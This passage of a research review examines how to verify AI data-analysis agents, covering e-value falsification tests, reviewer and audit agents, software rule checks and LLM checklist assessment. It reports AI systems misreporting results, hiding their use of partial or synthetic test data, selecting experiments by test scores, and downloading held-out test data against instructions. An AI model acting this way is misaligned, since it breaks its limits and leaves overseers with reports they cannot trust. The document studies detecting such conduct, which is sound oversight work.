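The error analysis leaves out mistakes in runs that reached the right conclusion. In the LCP2 run, the execution agent saw a shortened list of gene names and wrongly concluded that the gene was missing, so the first test never ran. The second test found no contact with the relevant proteins. Yet the final summary reports a "strong expression correlation" and "confirmed physical interactions". These checks are meant to prevent such silent errors, but the e-value does not protect against them. A program could instead fill in the results of each round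 directly from the record.

### Criticism and later work

No one seems to have independently replicated POPPER. Fa and Culjak (2026), in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, welcome its approach but object that it only reanalyses existing data. They want agents to design new experiments that could distinguish between competing explanations.

To show how flexible an analysis of existing data can be, they gave two agents the same US health survey. One had to find a link between higher vitamin D and less depression, and the other had to find no link. Both succeeded with defensible choices (p = 0.0006 and p = 0.855). The results conflict less than they seem to from the p-values, because the second agent's 95% interval includes the first agent's estimate. For each 10 nmol/L of vitamin D, the first agent estimated a change of −0.045 points on a depression scale, and the second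 agent's interval runs from −0.050 to +0.060.

E-values remain valid when an agent chooses when to stop, but not when it tries many versions of one test and submits the best. A single test can be enough to pass POPPER's threshold, since a p-value of 0.0006 becomes an e-value of 20. POPPER's execution agent sees the data while it chooses its method. In the LCP2 run, it sorted the tissues by the gene's activity before deciding which three to call immune tissues. The choices were sensible, but fixing the list beforehand would have removed any doubt about whether the data influenced them.

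Later systems reuse different parts of the design. *ULTRADISCOVERY* (2026) still attempts falsification and screens the tests, but it replaces the statistical test with a count of contradicted predictions, so it doesn't need valid p-values but loses the error guarantee. *Agent Evaluation Without Ground Truth* (2026) uses e-values to judge whether an agent's decisions were correct while their effects are still emerging, and *E-valuator* (2025) applies sequential tests to verifiers of agents' work.

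DISCO, the method by Madras and colleagues for finding patterns in a model's behaviour, avoids POPPER's two main weaknesses. It tests each hypothesis directly instead of testing its indirect consequences, and each test uses new outputs that don't depend on the old ones. One hypothesis might be that a model writes longer recipes for a certain dish in French than in English. In each round, the agent collects new outputs from the model, tests the hypothesis on them and multiplies the resulting e-value into a running product, which measures the evidence so far. In the experiments, the agent stopped testing a hypothesis after three rounds, or earlier if its evidence reached 50 or fell below 0.99.

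Madras and colleagues compared DISCO's final selection, which controls the false discovery rate (FDR), with POPPER's rule of accepting each hypothesis whose evidence reaches 1/α. In simulations where real patterns were rare, POPPER's rule exceeded the FDR target. With real models, its estimated FDR was only about 1%, perhaps because the agents mostly proposed patterns that existed. The rule made slightly more true discoveries per run than DISCO's selection on text tasks (7.9 against 7.1) and fewer on image tasks (5.9 against 6.9).

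DISCO can easily collect new evidence because it studies a model that it can query as many times as the budget allows. An agent with one fixed table can't gather more data this way, and Madras and colleagues leave the reuse of data as an open question.

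## Reviewer agents that audit another agent's analysis

POPPER accepted a false claim about a gene because its execution agent looked up the wrong genetic variants. A careful reader of the code could have caught the mistake. A reviewer agent is a separate model instance that inspects another agent's work in this way. AutoKaggle's Reviewer and POPPER's relevance checker are simple examples.

Reviewer agents differ in what they see, what they may do and how independent they are of the agent they audit. *DiscoveryAgent* describes a research agent with several kinds of reviewer. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026) tests another design, CrossAudit, which requires the auditor and the agent it audits to come from different developers.

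| Reviewer | What it sees | What it may do | Relation to the author |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiscoveryAgent's reviewer during a run | The report so far | Send comments to the agent in charge | Same model |
| DiscoveryAgent's read-only audit agent | Report, code and a log of every step | Answer questions and trace claims | Separate session |
| DiscoveryAgent's audit agent with execution rights | The same | Rerun or extend analyses in a separate folder | Separate session |
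| CrossAudit's auditor | The submitted files | Block the work | Another developer's model |

CrossAudit's auditor grades each finding as a blocker or as advice, and a program then computes the verdict. A failed software check always blocks the work. A blocker that rests only on the model's judgment either blocks the work or goes to a person, depending on the project's settings. By default, the author then has three rounds to revise. Because the author could delete a failing test to satisfy the auditor, another check reports deleted and skipped tests to the auditor.

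### Auditing the paper or the full record

Luo and colleagues examined two automated research systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. They invented a task, classifying sequences of coloured shapes by a hidden rule, so that neither system could know it from training. They flipped 20 or 30% of the test labels at random. A model that had learned the rule perfectly would score only about 80 or 70%, so a much higher score means something went wrong.

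Neither system trained on test data in its 20 runs. But Agent Laboratory evaluated its model on only part of the data in one run and on synthetic data it had made itself in another, and neither paper mentioned this. The AI Scientist v2 used partial or synthetic data in five runs, and its papers did not always disclose it. In four of those five runs, the reported accuracy was 97 to 100%.

Both systems also let test scores influence which experiment they pursue. Luo and colleagues gave each system five candidate experiments and reversed the test scores, so that the candidate with the worst training and validation results had the best test result. The AI Scientist v2 chose this candidate in 49% of trials, up from none before the reversal, and Agent Laboratory chose it in 10%, up from 1%.

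To find out whether a reviewer could detect such problems, they assembled 200 projects for each of four errors, half of which contained the error. A Gemini 2.5 Flash model audited each project twice, once from the paper alone and once with the logs and code as well:

| Error | Found, paper alone | False alarms, paper alone | Found, with logs and code | False alarms, with logs and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
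| Unsuitable benchmark | 67% | 52% | 87% | 42% |
| Data leakage | 47% | 56% | 83% | 22% |
| Misused metric | 42% | 44% | 76% | 29% |
| Selection on test results | 32% | 25% | 67% | 27% |
| All | 47% | 44% | 78% | 30% |

Given only the paper, the auditor did little better than guessing. Adding the logs and code helped a great deal, although the experiment doesn't separate their effects. Even with both, the auditor flagged 30% of sound projects. If one project in ten contained an error, fewer than a quarter of its flags would be correct. The model dates from 2025, and a newer one would probably do better.

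#### How the format of the record matters

DiscoveryAgent saves its conversations, results and report after every query, along with a version history of its code. Its developers tested whether these records help an auditor. They took 50 claims each from the final reports that DiscoveryAgent, the research agent Kosmos and an ordinary coding agent wrote on classifying variable stars. In each set of 50, they altered 25 claims to make the results look better, for example by enlarging an effect or removing a caveat. They repeated this with five different selections of claims.

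They measured success by F1, which combines the share of altered claims found with the share of flags that were right. A perfect auditor scores 1, and one that flags every claim in this test scores 0.667. With DiscoveryAgent's record, the auditing model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.965, or fewer than two mistakes per 50 claims. GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna scored nearly as high.

All three auditors did worse on the records from Kosmos and the coding agent than on those from DiscoveryAgent, and the gap was larger for Terra and Luna than for Sol. Kosmos supplied 50 separate packages of notebooks and transcripts, while the coding agent supplied a single folder of logs, code and figures. When Sol had only the reports, its F1 fell to 0.268 for DiscoveryAgent, 0.135 for Kosmos and 0.315 for the coding agent. It must therefore have missed well over half of the altered claims.

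Several of the errors that auditors missed were inflated results whose true values were hard to find:

- One altered claim raised the share of stars with data in a certain colour band from 44.3% to 58.7%. Only three of six audits of Kosmos noticed, because the relevant summary merely pointed to another file.
- In the coding agent's record, auditors caught inflated scores for rare star types in seven of nine audits. Several summaries there mixed results from different versions of the model.
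- All three audits missed the removal of a warning that the coding agent had used one validation set both to choose its model and to evaluate it. The evidence was scattered across separate experiments.

These tests measure whether an auditor can compare a claim with a correct record. If an agent uses the wrong variable throughout, its report matches its record, so the comparison does not reveal the error.

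The audit agents also found a real case of leakage in a project on predicting the effects of protein mutations, where DiscoveryAgent had downloaded held-out test data despite an instruction not to. An audit agent traced some stored predictions back to the download and identified the round in which it happened. The developers restored an earlier checkpoint, blocked the web addresses and reran the later rounds. They left Kosmos out of that comparison because it had also retrieved the benchmark's answers from the internet. In a genetics project, an audit showed that the agent had treated genes as related whenever their names began with the same letters, which undermined one round's conclusion.

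In a small trial, eight people had an hour to find 36 errors that the developers had inserted into a paper by DiscoveryAgent. Four of them had an audit agent and the full record, and found an average of 3.5 errors each, about a tenth of the total. The other four had only the paper and code, could not use AI tools, and found an average of 0.25 each. The groups differed in both AI help and access to the full record, so the trial can't separate the effect of the audit agent from that of the record.

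### Why author and reviewer can miss the same error

Two instances of one model have the same training, so they tend to make the same assumptions. If the model usually takes a column called "rev" to mean revenue, the author agent will use it that way and the reviewer will find nothing odd. A reviewer with a fresh context doesn't see the author agent's arguments, but it still tends to make the same assumptions.

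Suppose an agent makes an error in 10 of 100 analyses. A reviewer that misses 20% of errors at random would miss two. But if eight of the ten come from habits the reviewer shares, it might catch only the other two. A test with planted errors would not reveal this, because the errors a researcher plants don't reflect the analysis agent's habits. *RTLReviewBench* (2026), a study of AI reviewers for hardware designs, found that artificial bugs hid reviewers' misses, and recommends testing with real defects.

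Dong's results show that repeated readings by one model often catch the same faults. The auditor read short Python programs that passed their visible tests but failed hidden ones, and a single reading caught 10.7% of them on average. If every reading had an independent 10.7% chance of catching each faulty program, eight readings would catch about 60%. The eight readings actually caught 30%, and they also blocked 16% of correct programs.

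Repeated audits by the same model can all miss the same flaw. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026), a large language model audited 24 medical prediction models with planted flaws, three times each. It found the flaw in 69 of 72 audits. The three audits of each prediction model always agreed, and all three misses concerned the same flaw, so repeating the audits caught nothing new. *Complexity and Scale in AI-Assisted Workflow Management* (2026) similarly warns that agreement among ten review sessions of one model is weaker evidence than one might expect from ten reviews.

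Combining different models catches more faulty programs. When Dong pooled 20 readings from three models, they caught 48% of the faulty programs but also blocked 36% of the correct ones.

A model may also grade its own work too generously. In *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (Alexander, 2026), seven models wrote data science projects and graded their own and one another's. A model graded its own final project about nine percentage points higher than the other models did. General leniency can't explain the gap, because each model appears once as its own grader and its leniency cancels out across the seven. But the model had also revised the project to satisfy its own comments, which may account for part of the gap.

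Dong's comparison shows why such gaps should be interpreted cautiously. A stronger model from the same developer as the model that wrote the programs blocked 26 percentage points fewer of the faulty ones than an auditor from another developer. When Dong counted all findings, not only blockers, the same-developer model came out ahead, 59% to 35%. It had noticed more problems but rated fewer of them as serious. The two auditors also used different sampling settings, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of shared training.

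A model from another developer cannot resolve a question that the task leaves open. Dong's first three models missed 57 of the 110 faulty programs in every reading. For 44 of those 57, two model raters agreed that the task description did not specify the behaviour that the hidden tests required. A data analysis has the same problem if a retailer never explained whether returned orders count as purchases. The reviewer can guess no better than the agent that wrote the analysis, and may well make the same guess.

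### False alarms on sound work

Reviewers often find planted errors, but many also flag correct work. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) asked six models to review short statistical claims for "any statistical issues", and all six criticised every valid claim. Dong cites a test by Chelate and Heuer (2026) in which model reviewers detected planted flaws in statistical scripts almost every time but also flagged 17 to 50% of correct scripts.

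The wording of the task can change these rates considerably. Dong had the auditor read programs that each carried out one step of a scientific calculation. When the instructions opened with the whole problem, the auditor flagged 88% of faulty programs and 69% of correct ones over eight readings, partly because it complained that a single step did not solve the whole problem. When the instructions named the step, the figures fell to 73% and 36%. With a single reading, the auditor flagged 62% of faulty programs and 20% of correct ones. In *RTLReviewBench*, which tests reviews of hardware designs, the largest improvement came from asking reviewers to give their reasoning before their verdict.

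*What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) estimates that if 10% of programs were faulty, 35 to 59% of an LLM reviewer's rejections would be of correct code, depending on how one labels disputed programs. If 30% were faulty, the share would be 12 to 27%. A second reading by the same reviewer reversed only 28 of 167 wrong rejections.

Some apparent false alarms are justified. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research with enforced provenance* (2026) describes a test with 65 planted defects and 69 changes without one. A software gate and a model reviewer together stopped 64 of the defects. The model that detected the most defects also rejected the most changes without a planted defect, and each of these rejections used up one of the author's five submissions. But most of the objections identified real weaknesses in the code or its tests,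 so a developer who wants to measure false alarms has to read them.

Even useful comments may add little beyond the chance to revise. In Alexander's experiment, projects by models other than Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged a mark of 78% after two rounds of feedback. With the same time for revision but no feedback, they averaged 74%. This is a small gain for two reviews, and comparing reviewed projects only with first drafts would have made the reviewer's contribution look much larger.

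### Software rules or a reader with judgment

DAPLab, a research lab at Columbia University, argued in June 2026 that organisations should not rely on models to check rules about data. Its example is an agent that fills in a table of business expenses from a table of receipts. US tax law lets a business deduct only 50% of the cost of a meal. The lab gave two models the rule, a database query and its results, and asked them whether the query broke the rule. In each setting, five of the ten queries broke it. The best accuracy was 50%, which GPT-5.5 achieved by rejecting every query.

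The lab's alternative, Data Flow Control, rewrites each query so that the database enforces the rule as it runs. The rule for meals applies whenever a query uses receipts to write expenses. If a row comes from a meal receipt and claims more than 50% business use, the software removes the row and warns the agent. A second rule stops any query that adds an expense without reading the matching receipt, so the agent can't invent expenses. The checks add about a tenth of a millisecond to a 100-millisecond query.

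Ten queries per setting is a very small test, and the models could not query the database themselves. Larger experiments support the same conclusion for rules that someone can state exactly. In *From Prose to Properties* (2026), a fixed checker and two model judges examined the same evidence for research claims. The checker was right in all 504 cases, while the judges were right in 458 and 385. None of them raised a false alarm on the 19 valid cases. In the study of medical prediction models, a fixed script found all 24 flaws, but a person had to supply a list of established risk factors so that it could recognise a reversed effect.

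The usual reply is that only a reader with judgment can catch a wrong variable or an unsupported conclusion. The tax rule assumes the category column is right, so if the column lists a restaurant bill as "Travel", the rule allows the full deduction. DAPLab accepts that some rules need this kind of interpretation and lets a rule call a language model. Its software doesn't yet track data that an agent first writes to an intermediate table.

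Dong tested both kinds of check on research results and on data tables. For results, the software traced every number in a report back to the program's output. For data, it used a validator written from the table's documentation. The model auditor read each item four times:

| Item | Number | Flagged by software | Flagged by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong results, repeated consistently in output, results file and report | 25 | 0 | 23 |
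| Sound reports | 74 | 0 | 12 |
| Data tables with a planted fault | 140 | 92 | 65 |
| Clean data tables | 140 | 0 | 4 |

The software also caught all 49 reports that disagreed with their files. It could not detect a wrong number that was the same in the report and the files, whereas the model often worked out the right answer from the code. Two of the model's 23 correct flags were based on wrong calculations. Eight of its 12 flags on sound reports pointed to real mistakes that Dong had made in preparing them, such as a wrong unit label.

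On the data tables, the two checks found different faults and together flagged 112 of the 140. The model detected, for example, that three atoms whose radii span 135 picometres cannot have an average radius of 1.6. But it missed all 20 tables with duplicated rows and all 20 with a shuffled outcome column, because finding these faults requires comparing many rows. Each table had just 120 rows, so a reviewer that only reads the data would presumably do worse on larger tables.

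*PaperAnchor* (2026) found a similar split when it checked numbers in AI-written papers. Recomputation and an audit agent each caught most of the 16 errors a person had found, but they missed different ones. Recomputation failed when its formula gave a plausible value for a slightly different quantity, such as a rate with a different denominator.

Models can sometimes catch errors in the design of a study. *Can Large Language Models Detect Methodological Flaws?* (2026) reports that several models read a paper on gesture recognition and agreed that its evaluation did not support its claims about people outside the training data. The test used only one paper, which had a known flaw, so it doesn't measure how often models report flaws in sound studies. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) tests whether agents refrain from conclusions that their data can't support. Its three model judges agreed only moderately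 with experts and disagreed with one another. These results don't establish that today's models are good judges of whether a study supports its conclusions.

A reviewer cannot detect some problems by reading a single analysis. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) had agents with opposing viewpoints analyse the same data. The agents reached different conclusions, and an AI reviewer passed both sides' analyses at similar rates. People with doctoral-level statistical training also found sound analyses on both sides. If an agent tries many defensible methods and reports the one it likes, a reviewer needs a record of all of them to notice.

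It makes sense to run fixed software checks first, because they take little compute and are rarely wrong, and to use a reviewer for what remains. *VeriLoop* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) does this, with a read-only auditor from another model as the reviewer. On seven published papers by an automated research system, the fixed checks alone flagged 25 table entries that were missing from the logs or higher than the logged values.

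### From a reviewer's score to a decision

Many reviewers return a score after each step, such as 0.7 for a 70% chance that the final answer will be right. Someone then has to decide how low a score justifies stopping the agent. The scores are a poor guide if treated as literal probabilities. On a set of general-knowledge questions, stopping whenever Claude Haiku 3.5 gave a score below 0.4 stopped 60% of the runs that would have succeeded.

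*E-valuator* presents a method for choosing a threshold with a controlled false-alarm rate. It treats the reviewer as a black box and works as follows:

1. The developer collects a few hundred finished runs, with the reviewer's score after every step and a label for whether the final answer was right.
2. On one part of these runs, a simple classifier for each step learns to estimate g, the probability of success given the scores so far.
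3. The program converts g into a ratio, M = (1 − g)/g × π/(1 − π), where π is the overall share of successful runs. M measures how much more typical the scores are of failed runs than of successful ones.
4. On the other part, the program takes only the successful runs, records the highest M that each one reached, and sets a threshold that few of them exceed.
5. In use, the program updates M after each step and stops the agent if M passes the threshold.

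For example, suppose 60% of runs succeed, and after three steps the classifier estimates a 20% chance of success. Then M = 0.8/0.2 × 0.6/0.4 = 6, so such scores are six times as common among failed runs as among successful ones. If the ratio were exact, it would be an e-value, and a threshold of 10 would keep false alarms below 10% without step 4. Because the program only estimates the ratio, it sets the threshold using real runs. It uses each run's highest value because a long run gives the reviewer more chances to raise a false alarm.

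The threshold includes a safety margin for bad luck in the sample. To limit false alarms to 10%, the method sets the threshold so that the false alarm rate has at most a 1% chance of exceeding 9%. With 200 successful runs in step 4, the threshold is the ninth-highest value, so only eight of those runs (4%) exceed it. With fewer than 49 successful runs, the method can't guarantee the limit and never stops an agent.

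The table shows the results on the general-knowledge questions with a limit of 40%:

| Method | Successful runs stopped | Failing runs stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer's score at face value | 60% | 84% |
| Safe threshold on the raw score | 12% | 36% |
| E-valuator | 31% | 78% |

Stopping early also saves computing time. On a set of mathematics problems, the agent used 84% of its usual tokens and kept 86% of its usual accuracy.

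These experiments cover mathematics and question answering. For data analysis, a developer would need many past analyses with known correct answers, and new analyses would have to resemble the past ones. The guarantee also applies only to false alarms. If the reviewer gives an analysis with a silent error the same scores as a correct one, M stays near 1 and the agent continues.

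## Reporting checklists as automated review

A reviewer agent with open instructions chooses what to look for, so two reviewers may examine different parts of the same analysis. A checklist fixes the questions in advance. Researchers already use many checklists, and the EQUATOR network has collected more than 500 reporting guidelines for health research. A harness could have a model complete a suitable checklist for every analysis a data agent produces.

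### REFORMS, TRIPOD+AI and PROBAST+AI

REFORMS is the broadest of the three most relevant checklists. Its 19 authors work in computer science, data science, mathematics, the social sciences and biomedicine. Its 32 items form eight modules, from the goals of the study to the limits of its findings, and researchers who use it give the page of their paper that addresses each item. Kapoor and colleagues wrote REFORMS for studies that use a model's performance as evidence for a scientific claim. They exclude most business uses, such as predicting clicks on advertisements, because a company soon finds out whether those predictions are right.

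In *TRIPOD+AI statement*, Collins, Moons and colleagues (2024) present a checklist for reporting clinical prediction models, which estimate a patient's risk of having or developing a condition. They drafted candidate items, had up to 200 experts rate them in each of two survey rounds, and settled the wording at a meeting. The checklist has 27 items with 52 parts and replaces one from 2015.

*PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) is a tool for people who assess prediction models. It has 16 questions about how researchers developed a model and 18 about how they evaluated it. Both parts cover the participants, predictors, outcome and analysis. The reviewer uses the answers to rate the quality of the development and the risk of bias in the evaluation, meaning the risk that the reported performance is systematically too high or too low.

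The three overlap on the errors that matter most for automated analysis:

| Topic | REFORMS | TRIPOD+AI | PROBAST+AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting | Details of the split or folds, and how authors kept related rows together | How authors divided the data, and the number of participants in each analysis | Whether authors avoided scoring the model only on its own training data |
| Leakage | Why preparation and modelling used no test data, and why each feature is legitimate | No separate item | Whether there is evidence that authors avoided leakage and repeated every step in resampling |
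| Missing data | Percentage missing in each outcome class, and how authors treated the gaps | How authors handled gaps, and why they left out any data | Whether authors handled gaps appropriately |
| Uncertainty | Estimates of uncertainty and how authors calculated them | Confidence intervals for performance | No question on intervals, only on sample size |

### Complete reports and sound methods

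TRIPOD+AI measures how completely authors describe their work. Collins and colleagues state that it doesn't prescribe how to build or evaluate a model and that it is not a tool for appraising quality. An analysis can therefore satisfy it and still be wrong. Suppose a report of the pure-noise simulation included this sentence: "We chose the 100 measurements most correlated with the class in all 50 samples, then estimated the error by five-fold cross-validation." The sentence clearly describes the modelling steps and the validation method, as TRIPOD+AI requires, even though the procedure leaks held-out data into the choice of measurements. A reviewer using PROBAST+AI would have to answer that the authors did not repeat every step within the folds.

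A sound analysis can also be reported too vaguely for readers to tell that it is sound. An analyst might select features correctly inside each fold but write only that "a random forest was evaluated by cross-validation". *Machine Learning Prediction Models for Preeclampsia*, a review of models for a dangerous complication of pregnancy, relied mainly on the older version of PROBAST. Many of the studies did not mention safeguards against leakage, so a full assessment with the newer version would have been "dominated by underreporting rather than demonstrated bias".

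REFORMS is partly a reporting checklist and partly a test of the method. It requires a justification that data preparation and modelling used only training data. An author who selected features on all the data can't truthfully provide that justification, but one who doesn't know that this is leakage may provide it in good faith.

An automated reviewer that reads only the report can therefore measure completeness and catch the flaws the author describes. It also needs the run record to establish what an agent did.

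### Three items as automated checks

Most checklist items combine several questions, some of which a program can answer from the run record. The table divides three items this way. The division is a suggestion and does not come from the checklists.

| Item | Code, from the run record | A model, from the report | A person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation uses training data only (REFORMS) | Whether any step behind the score read test rows | Whether the text mentions processing before the record began | Whether that earlier processing matters |
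| Handling of missing data (TRIPOD+AI) | Counts of gaps, filled values and deleted rows | Whether the report discloses and explains them | Why the values are missing |
| Confidence intervals (TRIPOD+AI) | Whether a recomputed interval matches the report | Whether each claim about performance has an interval and respects it | Which new cases the claim covers |

#### Preparation before the test

The REFORMS item requires authors to justify that these steps "only use information from the training dataset". If the harness logs the rows that each fitted step reads, the central check takes a few lines:

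```python
test_rows = set(record["test_rows"])

for step in record["steps_behind_score"]:
    shared = test_rows & set(step["rows_fitted_on"])
    if shared:
        print(step["name"], "learned from", len(shared), "test rows")
```

This check does the same job as a guard at the split, but after the run instead of during it. The program must cover only the steps that produced the reported score, because analysts often retrain a finished model on all the data before using it, and a check that included this retraining would flag a valid analysis. A second search could look for patients who appear in both parts of the split, which another REFORMS item covers.

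The log starts when the agent opens the file, so the program does not detect feature selection done earlier. If a hospital supplied a table of the 50 measurements "most associated with the diagnosis", somebody has already used the outcome to select features. A model could flag that phrase in the data's documentation, but a person would then have to ask the hospital which patients it used for the selection.

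#### Missing data

The TRIPOD+AI item begins "Describe how missing data were handled" and also requires reasons for leaving out any data. Code can count the gaps in the raw file and compare the number of rows at the start with the number that reached the model. It should count them separately for each outcome, as REFORMS requires. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients died, and a blood test is missing for 45 of the survivors and 40 of those who died:

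| | Survived | Died | Share who died |
|---|---|---|---|
| All patients | 900 | 100 | 10.0% |
| Blood test missing | 45 | 40 | 47.1% |
| Left after deleting incomplete rows | 855 | 60 | 6.6% |

Only 8.5% of patients lack the test, but deleting them removes 40% of the deaths, so a model trained on the remaining patients would tend to underestimate the risk.

A model can check whether the report mentions the 85 deleted patients and gives a reason. It could also have caught the mismatch between report and code in AutoKaggle's Titanic example. Neither check can establish why the blood test results are missing. The sickest patients may have died before anyone could take blood. A doctor who knows the ward can explain why the results are missing, and the reason determines whether it is reasonable to fill them in.

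#### Confidence intervals

The checklist item is "Report model performance estimates with confidence intervals", including for key subgroups. A program that only checks whether an interval is reported would accept one computed with the usual cross-validation formula, which Roth found produces intervals that are much too narrow. A better program computes the interval from the saved test predictions. It randomly resamples the rows with replacement 1,000 times, recomputes the score each time, and takes the middle 95% of the scores as the interval.

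Even then, if 200 patients have five nearly identical scans each, drawing scans one by one treats the 1,000 scans as independent and makes the interval less than half as wide as it should be. The program should draw patients and include all their scans, which it can do if the record links each scan to a patient. If the report claims that the model will work in new hospitals, the interval should also reflect differences between hospitals. Someone has to decide which claim the analysis should support and which subgroups are important enough to report.

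The model's task is to find claims in the text that have no number attached. An abstract might call a new model more accurate even though the interval for the difference in accuracy includes zero.

### How well models judge adherence

#### Met and unmet items on CONSORT

CONSORT is the standard checklist for reports of randomised trials. In *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Identify Adherence to CONSORT*, He, Bian and colleagues (2025) had 16 models apply the checklist's 37 parts to 150 published trials. Two methodologists had independently judged each trial, and a third settled disagreements. About 70% of the items were met, 15% were unmet and 15% did not apply.

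He and colleagues report F1 for each group of items. For unmet items, its two parts are precision (the share of the model's flags that are right) and recall (the share of unmet items that it flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The better models scored above 0.85 on met items, with a maximum of 0.887. On unmet items, GPT-5 mini had the best score, 0.385, and most models scored well below 0.35.

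The first figure is less impressive than it looks because most items were met. A program that marked every item as met would score 0.82 on that group, yet it would catch no unmet items. On unmet items, a program that flagged everything would score 0.26, higher than GPT-4o's 0.166.

A model with an F1 of 0.385 is poor at flagging unmet items, whatever its balance of precision and recall. If it caught every unmet item, fewer than one in four of its flags would be right, and if every flag were right, it would catch fewer than one in four unmet items. If precision and recall were equal, both would be 0.385. For the average trial, which had about six unmet items, the model would then flag about six items, be right about two of them and miss four unmet ones.

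Part of the problem was that a model can confirm that a paper reports something by finding one suitable passage, but to establish an omission it has to check the whole paper against what a sufficient description would contain. Several models accepted a passage on how a trial generated its random sequence as evidence of allocation concealment, a different safeguard that keeps the staff who enrol patients from knowing the next assignment.

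The design of the test probably lowered the scores too. The models had to list only the items that were unmet or did not apply, so any item they missed counted as met. They also were not given the figures and tables. The most common error was marking an item, such as changes to the trial's methods, as not applicable when the paper did not mention it. He and colleagues count a missing statement as an omission, but a trial that never changed its methods has little to report, so some of these answers are wrong only under that scoring rule.

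#### Strict and lenient models

A study of PRISMA, the equivalent checklist for systematic reviews, shows that a model can be a much better alarm at the price of more false ones. Kataoka, So and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models for automated PRISMA 2020 adherence checking*, compared models' answers with human ratings. In the table, a miss is an unmet item that the model passed, and a false alarm is a met item that it flagged:

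| Model | Reviews | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10 | 66% | 3% |
| Qwen3-Max | 120 | 51% | 5% |
| GPT-5 | 10 | 14% | 23% |

The 120 reviews came from a different medical field than the ten, so the rows are only roughly comparable. A typical review left about 20 of 53 items unmet. At these rates, Qwen3-Max would flag about ten of those 20 items, with one or two false alarms, and GPT-5 would flag 17, with seven or eight false alarms. GPT-5 seems better as an alarm if someone has time to read 25 flags. A run cost about 18 cents.

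Averages also hide items on which a check is useless. For each of 14 items, Qwen3-Max passed every review that didn't meet the item. One of the 14 covers the methods for tabulating and displaying results, which 92 reviews had left out. A developer should therefore measure misses item by item and drop the items a model can't judge. The model also needs the full text of the checklist. Across ten models, average accuracy was 45% without it and about 79% with it, whatever the file format.

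Whether a trial report passes an automated checklist review can depend on which model scores it. *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance* (Tsybulnik, Gillette and Heston, 2026) compared three models' scores for the same 20 trials. The average trial met 81% of the CONSORT checklist according to ChatGPT-4o, 64% according to Gemini 2.5 Flash and 55% according to Claude Sonnet 4.6. A journal that required 90% would have accepted five trials using ChatGPT-4o and none using either of the other models.

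No person scored these trials, so the study can't establish which model was most accurate. The models agreed almost completely on whether a paper gave its background and objectives. They differed most on whether it explained why the trial ended. Some of that disagreement may come from the scoring rule, which gave no points for items that did not apply. Trained people also disagree on checklist items, and Tsybulnik and colleagues cite a study in which two reviewers reached only moderate agreement on allocation concealment.

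#### Agreement with people on STROBE

Newer models did better in a study of STROBE, the checklist for observational research, such as studies that follow a group of patients over time. *Agreement between large language models, human reviewers, and authors* (Bilgin, Öztürk and colleagues, 2026) compared ChatGPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro with five human reviewers on 17 rheumatology papers, and included the checklists that the papers' own authors had filled in. All the reviewers agreed on 85% of judgments.

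Bilgin and colleagues measured agreement with a coefficient that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. It was 0.84 for items on presentation and context and 0.80 for items on methods, a small difference with overlapping intervals. Agreement was far lower on some individual items. Gemini and the senior reviewer agreed less often than chance would predict (−0.25) on the item about how a study dealt with patients who dropped out. The researchers had told the models not to infer missing details, whereas an experienced reader can often work out the answer from a flowchart.

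On whether a paper reported sensitivity analyses, which test whether a result survives different assumptions, the models' answers were closer to the senior reviewer's than to those of the authors, who tended to give themselves credit. But no item had an independent right answer. Only 17 of the 189 papers considered had a complete checklist that the researchers could obtain, and authors who publish one may report more carefully than most. High agreement on well-reported papers is weak evidence that a model can detect omissions.

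#### A tool that fills in the checklist

Tripathi, Enwerem and colleagues (2026), in *CheckSupport*, present a program that chooses a checklist for a manuscript and completes it. It runs on an ordinary computer, so confidential papers stay there, and takes 12.5 seconds on average. It works in four steps:

1. A model reads the first 2,000 characters and picks a checklist.
2. It writes notes on what each section of the checklist covers and where papers usually report it.
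3. It extracts the relevant passages for each section.
4. It answers each item separately from those passages, and states when the information is absent.

The last step avoids a weakness of the CONSORT test, because an item the model misses does not count as met by default. On papers about AI in radiology, CheckSupport chose the right category in 90% of cases and got 88% of items right. Tripathi and colleagues don't give separate accuracy figures for reported and missing items, so it is unclear how often the program detected an omission. Some errors occurred because the information lay outside the passage the model processed.

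CheckSupport can save an author time, but its output is not independent evidence about an analysis. If a data agent writes a report and a second model completes a checklist from it, the checklist contains only information from the report, so any error the agent left out will be missing from the checklist too.

#### Tests closer to machine learning

No published test seems to measure how accurately models apply REFORMS, TRIPOD+AI or PROBAST+AI, though some reviewers already use models for this. For *Is it possible to detect suicide risk on social media?*, ChatGPT made preliminary PROBAST+AI judgments. Two people then reviewed them and decided the final ratings, so those ratings do not show how often ChatGPT was right.

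The nearest equivalent uses CONSORT-AI, an extension of CONSORT for trials of AI systems. In *Using Large Language Models to Assess the Consistency of Randomized Controlled Trials*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2025) had six models from early 2024 check 41 trials against its 11 additional items. The best model matched an earlier human assessment on 86.5% of items. But the six models averaged only 48.8% agreement with that assessment on the criteria for including or excluding input data, an item similar to those on missing and excluded data in the other checklists.

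Judging risk of bias seems harder for models than judging whether a report is complete. In *Large Language Model Risk of Bias Assessment for Studies in Environmental Health*, GPT-5 mini rated 128 observational studies. People had already picked out the relevant passages, so the model only had to judge them. Its ratings matched the reference standard in 64.5% of cases, compared with 87.5 to 91.4% for individual people.

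A direct test would now be easier to run because *Adherence to TRIPOD+AI guideline* (de Kanter, Kaul and colleagues) provides a tool for measuring adherence to that checklist. The test should include papers with many unmet items and report misses and false alarms for each item.

### Whether checklists change conduct

The best evidence that checklists change behaviour concerns code and data sharing. Kapoor and colleagues report that around half of the papers submitted in 2018 to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, included the materials needed to reproduce their results. The share rose above 75% after the organisers introduced a checklist in 2019, although sharing remained optional. There was no comparison group, and sharing may have been growing anyway. Anyone can also verify sharing by opening a link.

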